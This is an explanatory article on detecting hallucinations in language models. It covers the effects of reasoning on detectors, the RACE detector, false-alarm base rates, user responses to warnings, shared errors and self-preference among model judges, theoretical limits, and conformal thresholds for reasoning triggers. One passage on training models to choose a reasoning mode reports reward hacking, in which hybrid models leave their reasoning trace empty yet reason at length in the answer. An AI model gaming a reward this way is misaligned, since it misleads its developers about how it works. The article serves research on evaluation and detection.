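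Reasoning can also change the evidence a detector gets from an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) studied chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work step by step. They began with multiple-choice questions and used the probability of the chosen option to detect wrong answers. The table compares direct and reasoned answers for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

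| Test | Accuracy, direct → reasoned | Change in entropy | AUROC, direct → reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 67% → 88% | −93% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| CommonsenseQA | 59% → 72% | −93% | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 55% → 77% | −87% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

The model made fewer errors after reasoning, but its probabilities were less useful for identifying the wrong answers. Entropy fell because the model put nearly all its probability on one option, even when that option was wrong. Detectors that used reasoning became overconfident in much the same way.

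Reasoning may also make detectors less accurate by removing the errors that are easiest to detect. If it mostly corrects answers the model was unsure about, the remaining errors will be those the model was confident about from the start. AUROC would then fall even if reasoning made no individual error harder to detect. Cheng and colleagues found that wrong answers got higher probabilities after reasoning, but their experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

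Their larger experiment covered eight detectors, four models, three ways of prompting for reasoning, and four datasets of questions and news summaries. AUROC fell in 440 of 768 combinations, or 57%. This result is weaker than it sounds, because AUROC would fall in about half the combinations by chance if reasoning had no effect.

How answers are labeled also matters. For half the combinations, the researchers labeled answers by how well their words matched a reference, and for the other half by meaning. The table adds up their published counts for seven of the detectors. Each count is out of 48.

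| Detector | What it uses | Falls, labels by wording | Falls, labels by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 41 | 23 |
| In-Context Sharpness | Activations | 41 | 27 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | Repeated answers, compared by a language model | 40 | 28 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Repeated answers, compared by an entailment classifier | 35 | 21 |
| Hidden Score | Activations | 26 | 27 |
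| EigenScore | Activations across repeated answers | 20 | 28 |
| Attention Score | How strongly tokens draw on earlier ones | 18 | 23 |
| All seven | | 221 of 336 (66%) | 177 of 336 (53%) |

When answers are labeled by meaning, detection performance falls with reasoning only slightly more often than it rises. Reasoning tends to make answers longer, and labeling by wording penalizes longer answers, so faulty labels may account for part of the effect. The multiple-choice results are better evidence because they don't have this problem.

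Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods based on a model's judgment of its own answers suffer most and that comparing repeated answers is more robust. One of their examples shows a possible reason. A model told to reason gave a wrong answer when asked for Walter Matthau's first film, and it claimed to rely on IMDb and Wikipedia. Its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. When the researchers sampled more answers, a few gave the right film, *The Kentuckian*, so a detector that compares answers could still pick up the disagreement.

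Another experiment supports this distinction more clearly. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-14B with and without a request to think step by step. The table gives AUROC for direct and reasoned answers.

| Detector | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.80 → 0.68 | 0.66 → 0.59 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
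| P(True) | 0.73 → 0.67 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.79 → 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.62 → 0.68 | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.57 → 0.72 | 0.68 → 0.87 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.61 → 0.75 |

With reasoning on, token entropy became less informative on all four sets, while the two detectors that compare repeated answers improved in seven of eight cases. Some of that improvement may come from formatting, because reasoning let the software separate a short final answer from the working, and short answers are easier to compare.

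### RACE: scoring the trace and the answer together

Repeated answers can agree even when the reasoning behind them does not. Wang and colleagues asked a small reasoning model where a multinational company founded by someone named Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four attempts gave New York, a hallucination that a detector comparing only the answers would be unlikely to flag. But one reasoning trace settled on a company called "Smith & Nance", another on the advertising firm Ogilvy and a third on the brokerage Smith Barney.

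Their detector, RACE, looks for this kind of disagreement. It builds on a formula from information theory:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q)

Here Q is the question, R is the reasoning trace, and A is the answer. H measures how much something varies between attempts, and I measures how closely the answer depends on the trace. Total uncertainty is high if the traces vary, if the answers vary, or if the traces do little to determine the answers.

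RACE takes the model's standard output and five more samples. A small language model first shortens each trace to the steps that lead to the answer, because raw traces contain many digressions. RACE then adds up four scores:

- **Reasoning consistency** measures how strongly the other traces contradict each step of the main one. Steps that matter more to the answer get more weight.
- **Answer uncertainty** is a refined form of semantic entropy.
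- **Alignment** measures how well the main trace predicts the sampled answers.
- **Coherence** is the share of names in the original trace that are missing from the shortened one. If a trace mentions five companies and the short version keeps two, the score is 0.6. A high score suggests that the model was casting about for an answer.

The table gives AUROC for two of the seven reasoning models tested. SINdex is the refined semantic entropy by itself.

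| Questions | QwQ-32B, SINdex → RACE | DeepSeek-R1, SINdex → RACE |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.75 → 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.82 → 0.83 |
| NQ-Open | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.66 → 0.73 |
| SQuAD | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.88 → 0.89 |

In 27 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, RACE beat every existing detector in the comparison, usually by a few points. The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where ordinary semantic entropy reached 0.80.

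Most of what RACE gains from the traces comes from reasoning consistency. On HotpotQA, removing that score lowered AUROC by 2 to 3 points for the five models tested, while removing coherence lowered it by less than half a point. The traces also have to be shortened first. With QwQ-32B's raw traces on HotpotQA, reasoning consistency alone had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.79 with shortened ones.

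On one GPU, a small reasoning model took 31 seconds to produce a single answer. The full RACE procedure took only 49% longer because the GPU generated all six outputs at the same time, but a customer who pays by the token would pay for about six traces instead of one. The tests capped outputs at 2,048 tokens and dropped those in which the main trace had not finished, so they don't show how RACE handles very long reasoning.

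RACE needs the model's reasoning trace but not its weights, and some providers withhold the trace. Pradhan and Goley had to leave GPT-5.4 out of their trace analysis for this reason. RACE can also miss an error when every attempt reaches the same false answer by the same false steps.

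## What happens when the detector is wrong?

Even if a detector catches most hallucinations, four out of five of its flags can be wrong. Sound answers usually far outnumber hallucinations, so even a modest false positive rate produces many false alarms.

### Counting false alarms and misses

Chegini and colleagues measured a recall of 82.9% and a false positive rate of 17.3% for Lynx-8B at its default threshold with reasoning on. If a chatbot gave 1,000 answers, 50 of them false, a detector with those rates would catch 41 hallucinations and miss 9, but it would also flag 164 of the 950 sound answers. Only 41 of its 205 flags, or one in five, would be right.

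If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The table repeats the calculation for a stricter threshold, at which Lynx-8B's recall was 35.4%, and for a better chatbot that gives 10 false answers in 1,000.

| False answers in 1,000 | False positive rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Share of unflagged answers that are false |
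|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.3% | 41 | 9 | 164 | 20% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 1% | 18 | 32 | 10 | 65% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 17.3% | 8 | 2 | 171 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1% | 4 | 6 | 10 | 26% | 0.7% |

*Counts are rounded; percentages come from the unrounded counts.*

Flags become less trustworthy as a chatbot improves, because it produces fewer hallucinations while the number of sound answers, and therefore of false alarms, hardly changes. At the default threshold, the share of flags that are right falls from one in five to about one in 22, assuming the detector still catches the same share of hallucinations. If stronger models' errors are also harder to detect, as some tests suggest, the share of correct flags falls further.

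The best threshold also depends on how many answers are false. With 50 false answers, the default threshold avoids 23 misses but adds 154 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss does at least about seven times as much harm as a false alarm. With 10 false answers, a miss would have to do more than 30 times as much harm. A developer who switches to a more accurate model should therefore usually set a stricter threshold for flagging answers.

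### When a sound answer gets flagged

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. If it blocks the answer, the user loses correct information. If it has the model generate a new answer, the user waits longer and the developer pays for more computation, as Chegini and colleagues point out.

The new answer may also be worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a second attempt turned a correct answer into a false one 3% of the time. The 164 false alarms would then create about five new hallucinations. If the system retries until an answer passes, and the detector flags a true claim every time, only an answer that omits or replaces the claim can pass.

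Recent events are especially likely to cause this kind of mistake. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case at the small company Workloft. On 29 August 2026, its AI news filter picked up an Anthropic announcement of a standard for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment. It included a claim about cutting the time to re-lock a quantum computer's laser from 150 seconds to 6. A second AI agent judged the story a probable hallucination, partly because this detail seemed odd. The announcement was real, and opening the original page was enough to confirm it.

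Workloft had seen the problem before, when a panel of AI judges unanimously rejected a genuine research finding because its date fell after their training data ended. Giving the judges the current date stopped those rejections. But the date alone can't confirm that an event happened, so Churchill recommends fetching the source before any "probably fake" verdict takes effect. This is one company's account and gives no error rate, but the same error can affect any detector that relies on what a model learned in training.

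False alarms can also mislead people directly. PsyPost reported on a randomized experiment with 2,159 people in which ChatGPT's fact checks could reduce trust in accurate headlines.

### When a hallucination gets through

When a detector misses a hallucination, the user sees what looks like a sound answer. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) points out that a detector with 95% recall still misses one unsupported answer in 20, which can mean thousands of errors a month in a busy claims-processing system.

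The detector may make these errors more convincing, because a reader who sees warnings on some sentences may assume that the others have passed a check. *SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a detector that scores individual phrases, warns that its own design carries this risk. The risk is greatest for false claims that a model repeats in every sample, because such detectors tend to miss them.

Researchers who study misinformation call this the "implied truth effect". *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection* (2023) describes earlier work in which news articles without a warning seemed more truthful when other articles had one. Later results are mixed. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labels on AI-generated images made people more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with unlabeled, human-made images. The paper also notes that an earlier study of labels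 on headlines found no such effect. None of these experiments tested hallucination flags in a chatbot, where the effect is plausible but unproven.

### How people respond to warnings

The simplest warning is a fixed notice that the model can make mistakes. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 medical students to diagnose three ambiguous cases. Each student then saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when the advice carried a warning and 15.3% of the time when it didn't. The students already gave the advice little weight, so a warning could reduce its influence only slightly. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect in either direction.

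A notice did help in one part of a larger experiment. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, participants saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be right or wrong, and could change their answer. Some saw only the advice, some also saw a reminder to verify it, and some saw the advice with highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. The table covers the logic questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the model's.

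| What accompanied the advice | Followed the advice when it was right | Kept their own answer when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% |

Highlights made people reject more bad advice. They also seemed to make people reject more good advice, though that difference could be due to chance. Only the reminder improved the balance between the two, and not in the bean task. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning they see all the time. Their participants answered only four questions, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reminder would keep working.

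Highlights worked much better in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). When the interface marked a doubtful figure for cargo space, people became more likely to ask a follow-up question, and the accuracy of their decisions more than doubled. The choice depended on that figure, and people could look it up. In a logic question, there is nothing to look up, and a low-probability word may be unrelated to the flaw in the argument.

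More detailed marks don't always make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The others saw a score for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word.

Scores for each word made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step lowered people's confidence in their own answers but also led them to do fewer web searches and open fewer links. People apparently treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy.

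In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit when people had the source at hand. Twelve people used AI answers about fictional company documents to complete short quizzes, in 960 trials overall. They could open the documents at any time. Quiz accuracy was 78.1% with no highlights, 84.4% when a single color marked suspect sentences, and 87.5% when different colors marked contradictions and claims missing from the source.

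Adding a written explanation for each flag brought no measurable gain (86.9%), although participants ranked this version as more useful. They also opened the documents less often with explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers instead of 12, but the evidence for this difference is weak.

These highlights came from an unusually good detector. It flagged all 104 planted hallucinations and only 19 of the 501 sound sentences, so 85% of its flags were right. In another test, the researchers reversed the labels in half of the answers. Quiz accuracy was 78.6% on those answers and 90.0% on the others. The two sets contained different questions, so the wrong labels may not account for the whole difference.

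Users may also misunderstand what a confidence score means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about possible designs. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

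In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence scores and source labels had a small effect on how people judged an answer, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. For medical questions, people were skeptical whatever label they saw.

Telling users how accurate the detector is may help. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) had people judge which statements in game-show transcripts were lies. People did worse with advice from a poor AI lie detector than they did alone. When the researchers disclosed how poor it was, people's accuracy returned to normal. A good detector helped whether or not people knew how accurate it was.

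Developers may be reluctant to be this open. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), showing web search results beside an answer helped people spot hallucinations but also lowered their opinion of the model.

### When the detector and the model share a mistake

A language model used as a detector may have learned the same falsehood as the model it checks. If a wrong date appears on many websites, both models may assign it a high probability because it was in their training data. The detector then approves the date, no matter how many times the developer repeats the check.

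In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. They used two large collections of answers and looked only at the questions both models got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
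| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between two models' errors, but their figure also includes questions that the second model answered correctly, and the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a short list. A detector from another company can therefore catch many errors, but it is less independent of the model it checks than it appears.

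Shared errors also distort evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked errors it shared with them as correct. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. The overestimates were especially large for models from the same company as the grading model.

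More reasoning effort doesn't necessarily correct a detector's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized grading models and found that, even at high reasoning effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one specialized model's confident errors. A false belief common to all the models could explain this, but some of these "errors" may instead reflect unstated habits of the human graders.

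Judges can also favor their own writing, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls self-preference bias. This bias is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that try to separate bias from quality, for example by using tasks with verifiable answers. At least one study that adjusted for quality still found that judges favored models from their own family. Others link the bias to text that is familiar or probable to the judge. This would be a particular problem for hallucination detection, because a false claim that was probable enough for one model to generate may be just as probable to a related model acting as judge.

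### Is reliable detection impossible?

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a detector could work even with unlimited computing power. The paper treats detection as a game with a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. An adversary secretly picks the real world, K, and a set G of statements that a language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K.

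The adversary shows the detector the true statements one at a time and must eventually show them all. At each step, the detector can check whether particular statements belong to G or to any of the listed worlds, and then it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some step onwards.

Their first theorem is that a detector can always succeed only if the same true statements would also be enough to work out which world is real. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 exactly when this is possible, and few collections of worlds meet her condition.

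For example, suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world 1, only statement 1 is true. In world 2, only statements 1 and 2 are true, and the pattern continues. There is also one world where every statement is true. The model can produce every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except that last one.

The adversary begins by repeating statement 1. The detector would get the same input if world 1 were real, so it must eventually guess that the model hallucinates. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector makes the same guess, moves on to statement 3, and continues forever. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector wrongly guesses "hallucinates" infinitely many times. However many true examples it gets, the detector can't determine from them whether the next statement is false or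 just hasn't appeared yet.

(The paper's own example, in which world i contains the multiples of i, doesn't show this. The smallest number that the adversary shows will eventually be i, which reveals the world.)

The theorem's proof works in both directions. A program that can identify the real world can detect hallucinations by comparing the model's statements with it. Conversely, a detector can help identify the real world by treating each candidate world as if it were a model's output. The true examples rule out any candidate that lacks a true statement, and the detector rules out any candidate that contains a false one.

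Giving the detector false statements labeled as false removes the difficulty. In the second theorem, the adversary shows the detector every statement, correctly labeled true or false. The detector guesses "hallucinates" once it has seen a statement labeled false that the model can produce. Such a statement eventually appears if and only if the model hallucinates, so this strategy works for every collection of worlds in the framework.

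Practical detectors can be useful despite the first theorem. The theorem requires a detector to eventually stop making mistakes in every possible world, and one that catches 90% of hallucinations would fail that test but still be useful. The theorem also concerns whether a model ever hallucinates. Today's models plainly do, and users need to know which answers are false. A detector that compares an answer with a supplied document has a different task, and many trained detectors already learn from labeled false examples.

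The second theorem doesn't guarantee a good detector either. Its strategy may not work until the model's particular false statement appears among the labeled examples, whereas a practical detector has to recognize falsehoods it has never seen. The theorem also assumes perfect labels, which real datasets don't have. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and whether it could work despite wrong labels.

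### Thresholds and statistical guarantees

A developer can reduce mistakes by setting the detector's threshold using answers from the application where it will run. At its default threshold, Lynx-8B wrongly flagged 4.2% of sound answers about COVID-19 but 45.0% of those that required counting or arithmetic. For 950 sound answers, those rates would mean about 40 and 428 false alarms, respectively.

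To set a local threshold, the developer has people label a sample of answers, runs the detector on them, and picks the cutoff score that gives an acceptable false positive rate. The sample has to be fairly large, because with only 100 sound answers, a 1% false positive rate depends on a single answer.

Conformal prediction turns this procedure into a statistical guarantee. The developer collects n sound answers, called the calibration set, and computes for each new answer

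p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

where k is the number of calibration answers that score at least as high as the new one. If 4 of 999 calibration answers do, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The detector flags the new answer if p is at most the chosen false positive rate, such as 0.01. If the new answer is sound and comes from the same mix as the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The calibration set needs at least 99 answers, because otherwise p can never be as low as 0.01.

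*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) extends this idea to several detection scores. Its method keeps the false alarm rate below a chosen limit with high probability if it is calibrated on enough prompts that don't produce hallucinations.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that gives random scores could meet it while catching just 1% of hallucinations. The guarantee also doesn't set the precision, which still depends on the base rate.

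The guarantee can fail when the questions change. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) make this point about conformal methods in general in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, and *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates it with images. The guarantee no longer held after the mix of diagnoses in the test set changed, and even before the change it didn't hold for each diagnosis separately. Similarly, a hallucination detector could average 1% false alarms but have a much higher rate on legal questions. Recalibration fixes this only until the mix changes again.

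Some methods are designed to adapt to such changes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested one on hallucination detection, with a target for recall instead of false alarms. Both the standard method and the adaptive one came close to the target on average, but the standard method's recall varied more between mixes of questions.

### Second detectors and human checks

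A second detector helps only if it catches hallucinations that the first one misses. Suppose each detector catches 80% of hallucinations, and the system flags an answer when either detector does. The pair misses 4% of hallucinations (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same ones. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* multiplies the miss rates of its several layers of checks, which underestimates the combined miss rate if the layers tend to miss the same hallucinations.

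Two detectors that each flag 1% of sound answers can also together flag nearly 2%. If the system requires both to flag an answer, false alarms fall but misses rise. A developer can make the detectors less likely to miss the same errors by combining different kinds of evidence, such as a probe and a comparison with a source, instead of using two similar language models. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each combination of model and judge on answers already known to be right or wrong.

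People can supply those known answers by reviewing a random sample. *HALT* (2026), which presents a detector based on token probabilities, advises human review of both flagged and unflagged answers in safety-critical settings. Reviewing only flagged answers shows the detector's precision but not how many hallucinations it missed.

Misses are hard to find in a small sample. In the first row of the table at the start of this section, 1.1% of the unflagged answers are false. About a third of random samples of 100 such answers would contain no false ones, which could make the detector look perfect. With samples of 300, only about 4% would contain none.

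Reviewers make mistakes too, even with training. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictional cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those who received advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound advice. Reviewers may do better if they judge an answer against its source before seeing the detector's verdict, so that a missing flag can't reassure them.

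## Can a system reason only when it is likely to be wrong?

Reasoning takes time and tokens, and on factual questions it sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. A system that reasoned only where it helps would be faster, use fewer tokens and be more accurate than one that always reasons. Developers and researchers have tried three ways to build one. In the first, a router, which is a separate program, picks a mode based on the question before the model starts. In the second, the model learns to pick its own mode. In the third, the model answers directly and a detector scores the answer. If the detector flags the answer, the system reasons, searches or abstains.

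### How much there is to gain

In a test by Wang and colleagues at the University of Maryland, Qwen3-8B answered 52.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly with reasoning off and 56.4% with it on. It answered 63.9% correctly in at least one mode. A system that always picked the better mode would therefore score 63.9%, and would need to reason on only the 11.7% of questions where reasoning corrects a wrong answer. Some of this gain is unachievable because the model's answers also vary by chance within each mode.

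Real detectors make mistakes. Suppose one flags 80% of the wrong direct answers and 20% of the right ones, and every flag switches reasoning on. The system then reasons on about 49% of the questions. If the flags are independent of what reasoning would do to an answer, the system makes 80% of the possible corrections and spoils 20% of the answers that reasoning can spoil:

52.2% + 0.8 × 11.7% − 0.2 × 7.5% = 60.1%

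That is almost four points better than always reasoning, with reasoning on half as many questions.

The flags are probably not independent of which right answers reasoning would overturn, though. A detector that measures uncertainty tends to flag the right answers the model was least sure of, and reasoning may be most likely to overturn those. If the detector flags every right answer that reasoning would change to a wrong one, accuracy is only 54.1%, which is worse than always reasoning.

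| What the detector flags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every answer that reasoning would correct, and none that it would spoil | 63.9% |
| 80% of those it would correct and 20% of those it would spoil | 60.1% |
| 80% of those it would correct and all of those it would spoil | 54.1% |
| As few as possible of those it would correct and all of those it would spoil | 46.9% |

The detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in every row, so a developer can't tell from those two figures whether the combination will help. In the last row, the model makes most of the flagged errors in both modes. It makes this kind of error on facts it never learned, and although such errors may be easy to flag, reasoning can't correct them.

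Wang and colleagues also trained three systems to choose the mode for Qwen3-8B, using questions on which the two modes clearly differed. A separate classifier that read only the question reached 54.9% on TriviaQA. The model itself reached 52.4% after fine-tuning on examples of when to reason, and 56.1% after reinforcement learning. None of the three did better than reasoning on every question. Apparently, it is hard to predict from the wording of a trivia question whether a trace will help a particular model recall the answer.

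### Routers and models that choose for themselves

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model. According to OpenAI, the choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on measured correctness, users' preferences between responses and when users switched models manually. Preferences and switches reflect what users like, which may include a confident false answer.

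In *When to Reason*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested an open-source router for vLLM. A small classifier sorts each question by its content, and the router turns reasoning on only for the kinds of question that seem to need it. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 58.6% with the router and 48.3% without it. The router also cut token use by 48.5% and average response time from 24.8 to 13.1 seconds.

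These gains may not carry over to other questions, because the researchers trained the classifier on about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro itself. They also ran the model without the router in several configurations, some with reasoning on and some with it off, but don't state which one scored 48.3%. If reasoning was off for that score, the comparison is weak evidence of what the router loses by skipping reasoning.

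A model that chooses for itself whether to reason needs no separate program to decide. In *Thinkless* (2025), the model's first token is a marker for either reasoning or a short answer. The model first learns to imitate a reasoning model after one marker and an ordinary model after the other. Reinforcement learning then teaches it which marker to choose. *AdaptThink* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, but its experiments covered only models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained only on mathematics.

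Such training can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the developers wanted. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) tries to prevent this. One likely weakness of these training methods is that they classify a response as direct if its trace is empty or it begins with the right marker. Hybrid models can leave the trace empty and still reason at length in their answers.

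Choosing a mode doesn't require training. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on six models and five sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B without extra training.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning always off | 52.4% | 5,500 |
| Reasoning always on | 50.9% | 16,400 |
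| Instructions tell the model to match its reasoning to the difficulty | 57.6% | 12,400 |
| The model rates the difficulty first, and the system sets the mode | 54.0% | 14,300 |
| Reasoning starts when token entropy gets high | 55.8% | 21,200 |

*Accuracy is the mean of the five published scores. The averages printed in the paper are ten points lower in every row, apparently through an arithmetic error.*

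A simple instruction raised accuracy by almost seven points over always reasoning and used 24% fewer tokens. Part of that lead comes from one set of 30 problems, where three more right answers added two points to the average. The ranking of methods also varied by model. Switching reasoning on when entropy was high did best on DeepSeek-V3.1, but always reasoning beat every other method by at least five points on Seed-OSS-36B. On gpt-oss-20B, letting the model choose lowered accuracy by 3.5 points but used 80% fewer tokens.

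Ning and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose better. Training changed accuracy by only a point or two but reduced token use by 12% to 65%, so it mainly taught the model when to skip reasoning. The router saved the most tokens, perhaps because choosing between a few modes is easier to learn than deciding how long to reason.

### Reasoning when a direct answer looks doubtful

A trigger that waits for a direct answer has more information than a router. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested four signals: perplexity, P(True), stated confidence and the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. The model reasoned if the signal showed too little confidence. The researchers chose the threshold using a tenth of the questions, aiming to lose no more than one point of accuracy.

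*DART* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has the model write two direct answers. If they match, the system accepts that answer. If they differ, the model reasons, with a larger token budget when the entropy of the two answers is higher.

*ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) covers decisions with a fixed list of options. Its software reads the probability of each option letter after an empty reasoning trace and switches reasoning on if the highest probability is too low. Reordering the options alone changed the model's choice in 37.5% of decisions, so the software averages the probabilities over several orders.

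The table gives the best signal for each model that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested. "Perfect choice" means reasoning only where it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

| Source | Model | Always off | Always on | With trigger | Questions reasoned on | Tokens saved | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 54.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 68% | 13% | 85.0% |
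| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 67.8% | 83.8% | 82.8% | 74% | 19% | 87.9% |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 79.1% | 78.4% | 91% | 7% | 83.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, on MATH-500 | 76.6% | 85.6% | 88.2% | 22% | 35% | 91.2% |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | 62.2% | 82.7% | 81.6% | 62% | 19% | 85.8% |

*Savings are relative to always reasoning. For Lee and colleagues they cover all tokens, including the drafts; for the others, only the extra tokens that reasoning uses.*

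Most of these triggers lowered accuracy by about a point and saved a fifth of the tokens or less. With gpt-oss-20b, the system skipped reasoning on 32% of the questions but saved only 13% of the tokens, probably because the skipped questions were easy and would have had short reasoning traces. For Qwen3-8B, no signal consistently did better than choosing questions at random. On half of all questions, the model reasoned even though its direct answer was right.

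Lee and colleagues report a gain in accuracy over always reasoning, but it is small enough to be due to chance. The time saving is better established, with the average per problem falling from 68 to 30 seconds. When the two drafts agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time. Still, in 36 of the system's 59 errors, both drafts gave the same wrong answer. Asking the model to check its own draft would not have solved this, since that caught only 22% of wrong drafts.

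Agreement between drafts is much weaker evidence of a correct answer on multiple-choice questions. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 60%, two drafts will both pick it 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore exclude such questions. They also report gains of up to 22.5 points in programming, but there the trigger ran the drafts against the same tests that were later used to grade the answers, and a deployed system does not have those tests.

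Ding and colleagues aimed to stay within 1.5 points of the accuracy achieved by always reasoning, while reasoning on at most half of the decisions. All four models they tested met the accuracy goal, but the systems reasoned on 61% to 75% of the decisions because the trigger also switched reasoning on where it helped little. In multi-step arithmetic, the trigger switched reasoning on in 99.7% of cases, and accuracy rose from 37.5% to 100%. In chess puzzles, it did so in 97.8% of cases, but accuracy rose only from 40.4% to 45.8%. The model's confidence was low on both tasks, so it could not be used to predict where reasoning would help more.

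Predicting errors and predicting the benefit of reasoning are therefore different tasks. Ding and colleagues also asked the model whether each decision could be made at a glance. For Qwen3.5-27B, this reply was worse than confidence at identifying wrong direct answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.80. But it was better at identifying the decisions where reasoning helped, for this model and for two of the other three. A developer who chose the trigger for Qwen3.5-27B by its AUROC for errors would have picked confidence, the worse predictor of when reasoning helps.

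Developers can instead train the trigger to predict how much reasoning will help. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a router that learns from the accuracy and token use of both modes on the same questions. It switches reasoning on only if the predicted gain is above a threshold. This takes more labeled data because developers have to run and grade every training question in both modes.

A trigger can also limit the share of direct answers that are wrong. Ding and colleagues used a statistical test to set a threshold at which, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of those answers would be wrong. Qwen3.5-27B could then make 24.5% of decisions directly, and 3.9% of those were wrong. The 9-billion-parameter model was wrong too often when confident, so it could not make any decisions directly under this test. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the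 ones used to set the threshold.

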